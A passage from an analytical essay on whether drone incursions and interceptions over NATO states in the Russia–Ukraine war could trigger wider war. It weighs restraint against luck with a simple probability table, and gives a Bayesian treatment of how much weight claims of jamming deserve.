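On 25 December 2024, Russian air defences damaged an Azerbaijani airliner near Grozny during a Ukrainian drone attack. The plane crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. In October 2025 Putin acknowledged that two Russian missiles had exploded near it. The crash badly damaged relations between Russia and Azerbaijan, but Azerbaijan did not respond with force.

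Interceptions over NATO countries carry a similar risk. In September 2025, while NATO jets were shooting at Russian drones over Poland, a missile apparently fired by a Polish jet damaged a house in the village of Wyryki. If such a missile killed people and officials at first blamed Russia, leaders might have to respond before investigators had examined the wreckage. At Przewodów, the mistaken reports about Russia lasted only hours.

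### Restraint or luck?

The MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* argues that wars rarely begin inadvertently or without leaders' approval. This war supports that argument. Drones have hit nuclear bombers, an early-warning radar and buildings in NATO countries, and neither Russia nor NATO has attacked the other in response.

NATO and Russia both have strong reasons for restraint, and those reasons would still apply after another stray drone. NATO governments want to help Ukraine without fighting Russia, and the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung sees little sign that Russia wants or is ready for a conventional war with NATO.

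A quiet record can also be misleading when the number of serious incidents is small. If each incident independently has a chance p of causing escalation, the chance that n incidents all pass without it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The table shows the highest risk per incident that would still leave at least a 5% chance of a quiet record.

| Serious incidents without escalation | Highest risk per incident consistent with the record |
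|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |

The answer depends on what counts as a serious incident. Herem's figure of 39 drones over Estonia could suggest that the risk of a wider war is below 8% per drone, but most of them did no damage and gave nobody a reason to retaliate. Only a few events, such as the attacks on the radars and bombers and the deaths at Przewodów, tested leaders' restraint. Five such events would be too few to predict with much confidence how leaders would respond to a sixth.

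The political scientist Scott Sagan found a similar problem in the history of American nuclear weapons. He documented Cold War accidents that could have caused escalation, though some could have done so only during a crisis. These accidents happened even though the United States took great care to prevent them. The absence of a nuclear war therefore didn't prove that its safeguards were reliable.

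Luck probably helped keep the drone incidents mild, since the tank at Rezekne was empty and the drone over Kaunas didn't fall on the city. Restraint probably explains why governments didn't turn these incidents into military confrontations. They would be much less certain to show the same restraint if a drone killed 50 people in a Latvian school, because leaders would face far more public pressure to act.

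### Does "it was jammed" calm a crisis?

Jamming gives both governments an explanation other than an intentional attack. The affected government can accept it without looking weak, and Ukraine can apologise without admitting that it sent a drone into a friendly country. Ukraine and its neighbours have handled most of the Baltic incidents this way.

A country can use the same explanation to hide a deliberate incursion. On the night of 9–10 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland. Belarus, Russia's ally, said jamming had sent drones off course. Trump said the incursion might have been a mistake, but the Polish government insisted it wasn't. Poland requested consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, and NATO strengthened its air defences along its eastern border.

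The number of drones that entered Poland made an accident less plausible but didn't rule it out. Russia launched about 400 drones at Ukraine that night. In one of the estimates for Ukrainian drones near Estonia, 0.8% strayed. At that rate, about three of the Russian drones would have entered Poland if each had strayed independently. But stray drones tend to come in groups, as they did over Estonia.

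A claim of jamming is weak evidence by itself because a guilty government would make it too. Suppose investigators start out thinking there is a 10% chance that a flight was deliberate. If every government behind a deliberate flight would blame jamming, and 90% of those behind accidental ones would, the claim raises that chance slightly, to 11%. Now suppose the government also releases flight data showing a planned route well away from the border. If 60% of governments could do this after an accident, but only 5% could fake it convincingly after a deliberate flight, the chance falls to about 1%.

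Ukraine could keep such data from Russia by showing them only to the country concerned. This might reassure that government, but it wouldn't answer Russia's public accusations.

The excuse also becomes less persuasive each time a drone strays. Ukrainian planners may have been surprised the first time jamming sent a drone into Estonia. After dozens of such flights, they know that drones flown near the border at Ust-Luga may cross it. A later crash could still be an accident, but Estonia could reasonably ask why Ukraine kept using a route on which it expected some drones to stray.
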